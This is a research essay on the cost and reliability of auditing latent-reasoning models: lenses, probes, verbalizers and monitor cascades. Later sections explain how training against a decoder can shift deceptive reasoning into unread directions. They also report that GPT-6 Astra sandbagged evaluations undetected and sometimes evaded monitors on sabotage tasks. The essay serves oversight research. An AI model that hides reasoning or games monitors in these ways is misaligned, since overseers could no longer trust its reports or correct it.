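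Reading a recurrent-depth model completely requires reading tokens × recurrences × layers per recurrence states. For 1,000 tokens on Huginn at 16 recurrences, that is 1,000 × 16 × 4 = 64,000 core-layer states. The same text produces 256,000 states at 64 recurrences, and 192,000 in the larger Ouro model, which runs 48 layers four times. Six latent thoughts in a 12-layer GPT-2 produce only 72 states.

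If the model can stop early, S also depends on what the text is about. Geiping and colleagues let Huginn stop on each token once its output probabilities had almost stopped changing. Huginn ran about 3.5 more recurrences per token on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics, which adds about 14 core-layer states per token.

### What it costs to read a state

A logit-lens readout multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which takes about 2 × width × vocabulary size operations. For Huginn, this is 2 × 5,280 × 65,536, or 0.69 billion. One recurrence of the core takes about 3 billion operations per token, roughly two for each of its approximately 1.5 billion parameters. Reading all four core layers takes 2.8 billion operations, almost as many as running them.

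Over 1,000 tokens, the readouts add up to 44 trillion operations and the run itself to about 52 trillion, including the prelude and coda. Reading everything would nearly double the computing cost. But the ratio stays about the same for longer texts, because each new token adds a fixed amount of both. (This leaves out attention, which costs more per token as the text grows.)

The Jacobian lens adds one multiplication by a 5,280 × 5,280 matrix, which increases the computation for a readout by only 8%. Wang and Reid also used a more thorough method, which doubled or tripled the counts in their word-list test. It describes each state as a sum of word directions, selected one at a time, and searches the whole vocabulary for each selection. With 25 directions per state, reading all 64,000 states this way would take about 23 times as much computation as the run.

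Memory is a smaller problem for reading a run's states than for rerunning part of it. At two bytes per number, the 64,000 states take up about 0.7 gigabytes, and an auditor who reads them during the run need not store them. To restart a run from the middle, the auditor needs the attention cache, which stores information about earlier tokens for use in processing later ones. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that this cache normally grows in proportion to the number of loops, as does the time the model takes per token. Geiping and colleagues reduced Huginn's cache to four recurrences' worth of entries by overwriting old ones, without lowering its score on a conversation benchmark. An operator who did the same would save memory but leave the auditor without the overwritten entries.

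### Fitting the decoder

Wang and Reid fitted every lens on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, using one to three Nvidia B200 processors. The lens for the final state of Qwen3.6-27B took about three hours. For Ouro, the final-state lens took about one hour, and the lenses for the ends of the first three loops took another 1.6 hours. These fitting times are small if the auditor then uses the lenses on millions of answers.

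The compute needed for fitting depends more on the number of targets than on the number of layers. A Jacobian has one row for each number in the target state, and a backward pass normally yields one row for all earlier layers at once. If one recurrence's lens works for all of Huginn's recurrences, as Wang and Reid argue, fitting takes 16 times less compute with 16 recurrences and 64 times less with 64. But a reused lens could give wrong readings for the first few recurrences, where the state is still close to random noise.

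In Ouro, the auditor can fit each loop separately and then multiply the resulting matrices to get a lens that spans several loops. This limits the memory needed to the span of one loop. The method doesn't work in Huginn, which did poorly on the factorisation test.

The compute needed to fit a lens is independent of reasoning length only if a lens fitted on short passages also works on long ones. Wang and Reid measured readability on answers of at most 128 tokens, so it is unclear how well their lenses would work at the 5,000th token.

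### Why verification grows faster than reading

In forward chaining, Dilgren and Wiegreffe test each candidate step on three edited versions of the prompt. With n steps and c candidates per step, this takes up to 3cn reruns, and each rerun is up to n steps long. The total is therefore up to 3cn² steps of computation. With four candidates per step, the costs are:

| | 6 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
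| Steps to read | 6 | 200 |
| Reruns | 72 | 2,400 |
| Steps computed in the reruns | 432 | 480,000 |

The trace has become 33 times as long, and so has the reading. The verification work has grown about 1,100-fold.

Stopping each rerun at the step under test would save about half of this. Using the same rerun to test several candidates saves much more. If the auditor changes the time per crossword in Carmen's problem from 10 to 12 minutes, the new run gives a new reading at every position, and the auditor can use it to test every candidate that depends on the 10. With three edits for each number in the prompt, a 200-step problem with 20 numbers needs 60 reruns instead of 2,400.

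Shared edits must still distinguish between the candidates, which is harder in long problems. Changing one input may alter most of the later values, so a late reading that changes as predicted is stronger evidence for the whole chain up to that point than for any one step. The method also assumes that the model solves the edited problem in the same way as the original. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that the model might reorganise its reasoning or make a new mistake, and there are more opportunities for both over 200 steps.

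Edits to hidden states can share less computation, because each one changes a different state and needs its own run. The auditor can still reuse everything computed before the edit. Three edits at each of 200 steps would therefore require about 60,000 steps of computation, 300 times the original run. Following each edit for only five steps would reduce the total to 3,000 and make it grow in proportion to the number of steps. But this would miss effects that skip the nearby steps and appear later, such as the strong links from early thoughts to the last one in Coconut.

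A reading can also change between runs even if the auditor edits nothing, because batch size and numerical precision slightly alter the arithmetic. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) trained 768 probes under one configuration and compared their verdicts under others. During text generation, 2.8% of the verdicts flipped. The rate was 0.12% to 0.15% where both runs had produced the same tokens and 12.9% where the tokens had diverged. A latent-reasoning model has no written steps to reveal a divergence, so an auditor should also rerun the unedited prompt under the same conditions to see how often the readings change by themselves.

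### How errors accumulate

Suppose a decoder reads each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent. The probability that a whole trace is correct is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = 0.95^{\,n}$$

which is 74% for 6 steps and about 1 in 28,000 for 200. A typical 200-step trace would contain ten errors. For 90% of such traces to be completely correct, the decoder would need an accuracy of 99.95% per step.

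Errors are probably not independent in practice. If a decoder fails on fractions, for example, it may misread several steps in some problems and none in others, so more traces will be completely correct than the formula predicts. But accuracy per step may also fall as problems get longer. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for gold traces in Coconut on GPT-2, the success rate fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step ones. With constant accuracy per step, it would have been about 98% on the five-step problems, although part of the drop may come from the model rather than the decoding.

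### When one step is enough

An auditor needs the whole trace to support a claim about all of the reasoning, such as that each step follows from the last or that a lending decision never used the applicant's religion. One missed step could make such a claim false. But finding one step in which the model plans to deceive the user can be enough to raise an alarm, even if the auditor can't read the rest.

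Longer reasoning makes such a plan easier to detect if it shows up in several states. A decoder that has an independent 60% chance of detecting the plan in each state will catch a plan that appears in three states 94% of the time. But every additional state is also another chance of a false alarm. Consider an answer with 64,000 states, where one flagged state is enough to flag the answer. To keep false alarms below 1% of such answers, the decoder can falsely flag at most about one state in 6 million, assuming false flags are independent.

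Google DeepMind encountered this problem with activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden states. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts often close to a million tokens long.

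| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Selected probe, highest average over ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
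| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging a probe's scores over the whole prompt dilutes a short attack among hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Taking the highest score avoids this, but some harmless passage is then likely to score high by chance. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that takes a weighted average of the scores in each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It did nearly as well as the attention probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train. This saving is substantial because they trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points.

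### Cheap probes before costly checks

A linear probe takes 2 × width operations per state, or 10,560 in Huginn. Running one on all 64,000 states would take about as many operations as a single logit-lens readout. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model that reads the prompt. The probe's weighted error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

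That small difference understates how many more attacks the probe missed, because the weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, while Flash missed 14%. The probe also missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection, while Flash missed 21%.

Using the probe to choose which prompts to send to Flash works better than using the probe alone. The probe's classification is final when its score is very low or very high, and Flash classifies the rest. Kramár and colleagues found that this combination could achieve a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and that it did best when about 8% of prompts went to Flash. The error bars are wide, so the combination may not be more accurate than Flash, but the saving is large either way.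 *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also uses probes as a first filter for more expensive monitors. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), probes on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 outperformed several language models at recognising harmful prompts.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports similar reductions in compute at Anthropic, where classifiers look for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one version of the system, a small language model screened every conversation and passed about 10% to a model that used three times as much compute. The screening used about 77% of the total compute, so a more efficient second stage would have saved little. Replacing the screening model with a linear probe, and adding probes to the second stage, cut the system's compute to an eighth of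 that total, or a fortieth of what Anthropic's single large classifier had used. The new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, but that figure doesn't measure how many harmful conversations it missed.

Any such system will miss harmful cases that the probe confidently scores as harmless, because those cases never reach the second stage. Developers can write harmful prompts to train the probe, but to train one to detect deceptive planning in latent reasoning, they would first have to know which runs contain it.

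Verification can take up most of the total compute even if the probe selects few cases. Suppose the probe sends 2% of answers to an auditor, who reads all of their states and reruns each answer 60 times. Averaged over all answers, these checks would take about 1.2 times as much compute as running the model.

### Reading fewer states or directions

The simplest way to reduce the work is to read a random sample of states. If the auditor reads a share s of all states, the probability of missing content that appears in k states is about (1 − s)^k. An auditor who reads 10% of states has a 90% chance of missing content that appears in only one state, and a 12% chance of missing content that appears in 20. Sampling is therefore safest for content that persists, such as "Tokyo" in Huginn, which stays readable from recurrence 2 to the end. It is likely to miss a brief intermediate value or the moment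 when the model switches from one answer to another.

Reading only the last layers is riskier than sampling at random. Wang and Reid asked Qwen3.6-27B to describe the atmosphere at a sports match without naming the sport. Counting only words that met a strength threshold, they found related words that the model never wrote 123 times in the middle layers and not once in the last eight. They also asked Ouro which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. The wrong answer "euro" peaked at 259 occurrences in the second loop and then fell to 188, while "Italy" rose from 177 to 390. An auditor who read only the last loop would underestimate how prominent "euro" had been in the model's reasoning.

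The auditor can also read fewer directions within each state. The gradient subspace of Coconut on GPT-2 has about a sixth of the state's dimensions, so keeping only that part would cut the reading and storage to about a sixth. But a direction that matters in one problem out of 10,000 adds almost nothing to the total gradient energy, so the subspace would tend to leave out the rare content that may interest an auditor most.

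Reading only directions that correspond to words leaves out most of the state. Using up to 50 word directions per state, Wang and Reid accounted for 21.5% of the variance in Ouro's states, 10.2% in Huginn's and 4.3% in Qwen's. The share of variance is a poor guide to importance, since Ouro got no answers right when ten of these directions were removed from every edited loop. Still, the remaining variance may contain reasoning that no single word describes.

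### Decoders that write text

Some decoders describe a state in sentences instead of single words. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes a typical design, in which a small adapter turns one hidden state into a few artificial input tokens and a language model then writes a text about them. Such descriptions could help with a plan that no single word expresses, but they require far more computation than a lens. If the decoder is a copy of the model under study and writes 100 tokens per state, ten descriptions require about as much computation as a 1,000-token answer. Describing all 64,000 of Huginn's states would require as much as 6,400 such answers, and even one description per token of the answer would require as much as 100 answers.

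The descriptions also contain errors that are hard to notice. Natural language autoencoders, introduced by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, train two copies of the model together, one to describe a state and the other, the decoder, to reconstruct the state from the description. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) points out that the descriptions include demonstrably false claims about the text the model was reading, at a rate that does not fall with training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training made the descriptions more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also added unsupported details. They slowed the growth of these details by training the decoder on the whole range of states that would fit a description instead of a single reconstruction.

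A good reconstruction is not enough to show that a description is right. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) corrects for the fact that even unrelated states resemble each other:

$$\tilde r = \frac{\cos(\hat h, h) - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

Here ĥ is the reconstruction of the state h, and the floor is the average similarity between reconstructions and the wrong states. If the floor is 0.7, a similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a score of only 0.67. The paper also argues that a claim in the description can affect the reconstruction without affecting the model itself.

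*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about hidden states. In an informal test, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 described a film and got three of 14 details wrong. The oracle flagged three statements as wrong, two of them correctly. Asking Qwen3 follow-up questions about its statements worked about as well and required no access to its hidden states.

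## Whether a reading holds on larger models and after further training

Most of the models that researchers have read successfully are unusually easy to read. The training data for Coconut and CODI include written solutions, so researchers can compare a decoded trace with the written one. The models usually take about six latent steps, and many of their results are numbers that fit in one token. A leading model might reason for much longer, about subjects with no standard solution, in states that no single word describes.

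Such a model could differ from the test models in three ways. It could be much larger, its hidden states could correspond less closely to words, or its developer could have trained it further after the auditor fitted a decoder. A real system may differ in all three ways at once, but the evidence covers each one separately.

### Larger models

Chang and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, which they describe as large-scale, but Llama-3.1-405B, released in 2024, is about 50 times as large. Dilgren and Wiegreffe verified Coconut's traces much less often on the 1-billion-parameter Llama than on GPT-2, even though those two models are much closer in size.

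The best evidence from a larger model comes from Qwen3.6-27B, the conventional model that Wang and Reid used for comparison. They removed the ten word directions that best described each state in Qwen's middle layers. Qwen still gave 23 of its 36 correct answers, whereas Ouro and Huginn had lost almost all of theirs. Removing ten unrelated directions left Qwen with 35. The readable directions therefore mattered to Qwen, but an auditor who read only those directions could miss much of what its answers depended on.

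Interventions were no less effective on Qwen, however. Exchanging one concept for another changed 42% of its answers in the intended way, compared with 38% of Ouro's. The differences in readability may not be due to size, because Qwen also has no loops and its training did not score predictions at intermediate points. Wang and Reid think that how the models were trained explains the pattern better than their size. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train the same design at several sizes and repeat the tests on each.

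Larger looped models may also use fewer loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay from September 2026, includes a survey in which the largest looped model, with 20 billion parameters, runs only two loops. An AI model wrote that survey, and the essay's author had not read most of the papers in it. If the trend is real, auditors will have fewer loops to examine, but each may involve more computation.

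### Hidden states with less connection to words

The logit lens and the Jacobian lens rely on the model's output layer, so they work best if intermediate states resemble the states that the output layer normally turns into words. Ouro's per-loop loss encourages this resemblance. Huginn's training has no such loss, yet Wang and Reid found that the logit lens's top token matched the next token the model wrote at 15% to 25% of positions throughout its recurrences. The rate never exceeded 9% in Qwen's layers 8 to 40, and it was 1% to 7% in the middle of Ouro's loops.

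Wang and Reid suggest that Huginn's states are readable because the number of recurrences varied during training. Since the model might have to answer after almost any recurrence, its states had to stay fairly close to a usable output. If they are right, a developer who always trained with 32 recurrences could make the earlier states harder to read without changing the architecture. Nobody has tested this with two otherwise identical models.

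Coconut and CODI have a different connection to words, because researchers usually apply these methods to a model that has already learned to process text. If a model learned to use continuous thoughts from the start of pretraining, there would be less pressure for those thoughts to stay similar to embeddings. Huginn and Ouro learned to use recurrent depth in pretraining, but on ordinary text, so they are only partial evidence about what would happen in that case.

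One response is to train a decoder together with the latent thoughts. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) trains one that turns the thoughts into written reasoning. A question passed the paper's reading test if the decoded text contained every intermediate result from a reference solution in the right order. About half of the questions passed, more than with any of the other methods compared. The comparison favours the new decoder, though, because it could write out complete numbers, while the researchers read the other methods' thoughts from single top tokens.

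The researchers also used pairs of questions that differed in one intermediate value. The decoded reasoning usually showed the changed value, and the answer followed the decoded reasoning far more often than with the other methods. This is better evidence than a match with a reference solution alone. But the reading test still needs a reference solution, so it can't measure the decoder's accuracy on problems that lack one.

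### Restricting what the model carries forward

A developer can also force the information that passes between steps into a readable form. In *J-CoT*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this with the word directions of the Jacobian lens. They add eight extra positions, called carriers, after the prompt. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the carriers pass through layers 13 to 28 in each cycle. At layer 28, a fixed procedure describes each carrier's state h as a weighted sum of word directions:

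$$a = \arg\min_{a\ge 0}\; \tfrac12\|h - D a\|_2^2 + \lambda_1\|a\|_1 + \tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}\|a\|_2^2$$

Each column of D is the direction for one vocabulary entry at that layer, and the entries of a are the weights on these directions. The first term rewards a close match to the original state. The second pushes most of the weights to zero, and the third keeps the solution stable if several directions are similar.

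Only the weights pass to the next cycle. The model uses them to rebuild the carriers from the word directions of layer 12, adds the result to the carriers' original states, and runs layers 13 to 28 again. It does this up to eight times, stopping earlier if the weights have almost stopped changing. Suppose a carrier's state consists of 0.8 times the direction for "Italy", 0.3 times the direction for "currency", and a remainder that no combination of words describes. The next cycle receives the first two parts but not the remainder.

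With J-CoT, an auditor can therefore inspect everything the carriers pass from one cycle to the next, whereas with Coconut, the auditor can decode only part of a continuous thought and the model may use the rest. But J-CoT doesn't restrict the computation within a cycle. For 16 layers, the carriers can exchange information with each other and with the prompt in any form, so a cycle could complete several steps and pass on only the result.

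The words may also be misleading labels. Wu and colleagues say that the labels need not be complete concepts, and they judge the design by its performance rather than by whether a person can follow the weights. A weight of 0.8 on "Italy" might mean something different from 0.2, and a combination of words might mean something that none of them suggests alone.

Their ablations show how much accuracy depends on this restricted state. The figures are averages over two mathematics benchmarks, one coding benchmark and ProsQA.

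| Version of J-CoT | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full version | 53.9 |
| Exactly six word directions per carrier | 53.0 |
| Learned latent state instead of word weights | 50.9 |
| No reading of the previous cycle's weights | 49.5 |

In this comparison, the readable state scores 3 points higher than a learned latent state. With six word directions per carrier, an auditor would have only 48 weights to read per cycle, and the score would drop by 0.9 points. But the model still scores 49.5% without using the previous weights, so most of its correct answers probably don't depend on them.

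J-CoT also outperformed written reasoning, but only when both had the same limit on computation before the answer. Its trained version scored 54.0% on MATH-500, against 48.2% for written reasoning. Yang and colleagues reached 80.6% with another fine-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, which wrote about 2,000 tokens per problem. The two experiments used different training data, but the gap suggests that J-CoT is not yet a replacement for long written reasoning.

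Wu and colleagues also ran J-CoT on models of up to 405 billion parameters. In the largest model, raising the limit from 4 to 16 cycles increased accuracy on MATH-500 from 45.0% to 63.4%. The design can therefore work at a much larger scale than most latent-reasoning experiments have used, but higher accuracy doesn't show that the weights remain understandable.

### Further training

Wang and Reid repeated their full set of tests on Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which Ouro's developers made by fine-tuning the original model on about 8.3 million examples of mathematics, code, science and conversation. Most results changed very little.

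| Test | Ouro | Ouro-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed by exchanging a concept in loops 2 to 4 | 38% | 35% |
| The same exchange in loop 2 only | 21% | 17% |
| Correct answers kept without one concept direction in loop 2 | 100% | 97% |
| Correct answers kept without ten directions in loop 2 | 14% | 11% |
| Inserted concepts that became the top answer | 31% | 31% |
| Advantage in finding a passage's language when it is relevant | 0.25 | 0.00 |

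The last row is the clearest exception. The model answers a question about a passage, and the test compares how often the lens finds the passage's language when the question depends on that language and when it doesn't. In the original model, the lens found the language more often when the question depended on it. After fine-tuning, the lens found it every time, whether or not it was relevant. An auditor who had learned from the original model that a readable language is probably relevant to the task would draw false conclusions about the fine-tuned one. Wang and Reid treat this as a lead to follow up, since it comes from a single condition.

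Wang and Reid fitted new lenses to Ouro-Thinking for the rerun. The results are encouraging and show that the same procedure produces similar findings after this kind of training, but they don't show that the original lenses work on the fine-tuned model. To find out whether an auditor has to fit new lenses after every update, Wang and Reid would have to apply the original ones to it.

Wang and Reid also did not test Ouro-Thinking's written reasoning. The model reasons in text only if the prompt format triggers it, and they used the default format, in which it answers directly. Its hidden states might change more while it writes out a long solution.

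Decoders trained on particular states may be less robust. In an informal experiment on the Llama version of CODI, a tuned lens trained on the continuous thoughts worked on those thoughts but failed on other activations. A version trained only on the fifth thought may have overfit, since it produced "Therefore" at earlier positions where the other versions did not. An auditor should expect to recheck such a decoder whenever the states change.

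Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of having it imitate examples, could change the states more. Yang and colleagues used it to train SWITCH, their model that can switch between text and latent reasoning. They rewarded correct answers, properly placed markers, use of the latent mode in correct solutions, and sometimes brevity, but not readable states.

After this training, SWITCH entered latent mode on 58% of the MATH-500 problems, down from 81%. Its accuracy on the problems where it used latent mode rose from 66.7% to 79.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute the whole gain to reinforcement learning, but the two accuracy figures cover different sets of problems, and the model may have stopped using latent mode on some of the harder ones. This change also matters to an auditor, because a decoder's error rates from before the training would describe a different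 mix of problems, even if the decoder read each state equally well.

### Training against the decoder

A more serious problem arises if developers use the decoder's readings to train the model. Suppose a decoder gives each hidden state h a score s(h) for signs of deception, and the developer adds this score to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,s(h)$$

Training can lower the loss either by removing the deceptive reasoning or by moving it into a form that the decoder misses. For example, suppose the state is (3, 4) and the decoder reads only the first number. Training might change the state to (0, 5) and adjust the later layers to use the second number instead. The score would fall from 3 to 0 while the model's behaviour stayed the same.

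Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, which leaves many directions that a given decoder does not read. If further training shifted deceptive reasoning into one of those directions, intervening on the old direction would have no effect, which would seem to confirm that the model no longer reasons deceptively. Developers can also encourage this shift indirectly. If they train several versions and release the one that triggers the fewest alarms, they may select the version that the decoder reads worst.

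A restricted design such as J-CoT has a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues limit how far the meaning of a direction can drift by keeping the transformer and the word directions fixed. If a developer also trained the transformer and penalised suspicious words, the model could come to use the direction for "tree" to carry information about something else, while the auditor would still see the word "tree".

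Developers can reduce the risk by keeping at least one decoder out of both training and the choice between model versions. If the decoder used in training raises fewer alarms than before, but the held-out decoder raises at least as many, the first has probably become less reliable. Two decoders based on the same word directions may fail together, so the held-out one should use a different method.

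The most direct test would be to give a latent-reasoning model a hidden aim and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Because the researchers would know the aim, they could identify which signs the auditors missed. They could also check for false alarms by having the auditors examine an otherwise similar model without the aim. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) studies how to detect misaligned reasoning in models that, like Coconut, feed hidden states back into the model. The value of any such test depends on what information the decoder was given beforehand. A probe trained on labelled examples of the aim can show that the states contain evidence of it, but not that an auditor without those labels would have found it.

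### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Latent reasoning may already be part of a leading model. In a Fortune article about safety experts' concerns, Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI uses recurrent depth in part of GPT-6 Astra, following an earlier report by The Information. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. The reports are credible, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, does not confirm them because it does not discuss the model's architecture.

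Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If that is right, looping may have added little hidden computation per token. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, makes a similar point with Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs a stack of 22 layers twice and so has an effective depth of 44 layers. The essay on Astra's architecture argues that 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 separate layers. The main concern it raises is that developers may later increase the number of loops, which is easier than adding layers to a finished model.

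Depth per token may also understate how much hidden reasoning a model can do over a whole answer. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* describes how this could happen if the model saves memory by overwriting its attention cache, as Huginn can. Suppose the model runs ten recurrences per token but stores only five, so the sixth overwrites the first. The next token's first recurrence can then read the result of the previous token's sixth. Each token could extend the hidden chain by five recurrences, or about 5,000 over 1,000 tokens, without the reasoning appearing in the text.

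OpenAI has not said whether Astra stores its states in this way. In an informal test with written reasoning suppressed, Astra followed chains of simple calculations roughly three to four times as long as the next best OpenAI model could. This is weak evidence for hidden recurrence, because a more capable conventional model might also do better, and Astra could solve some of the problems with statistical shortcuts.

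OpenAI is much clearer about the written reasoning. Its overview says that Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol", the previous model. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning in ordinary-looking text.

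The overview says these findings are largely based on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the model's system card as also reporting results without such pressure, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the overall decrease "substantial".

None of this shows that looping caused the decline, since a conventional model can also learn to write less revealing text. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder even without such changes in architecture. OpenAI concludes that auditors will need techniques beyond examining the chain of thought.
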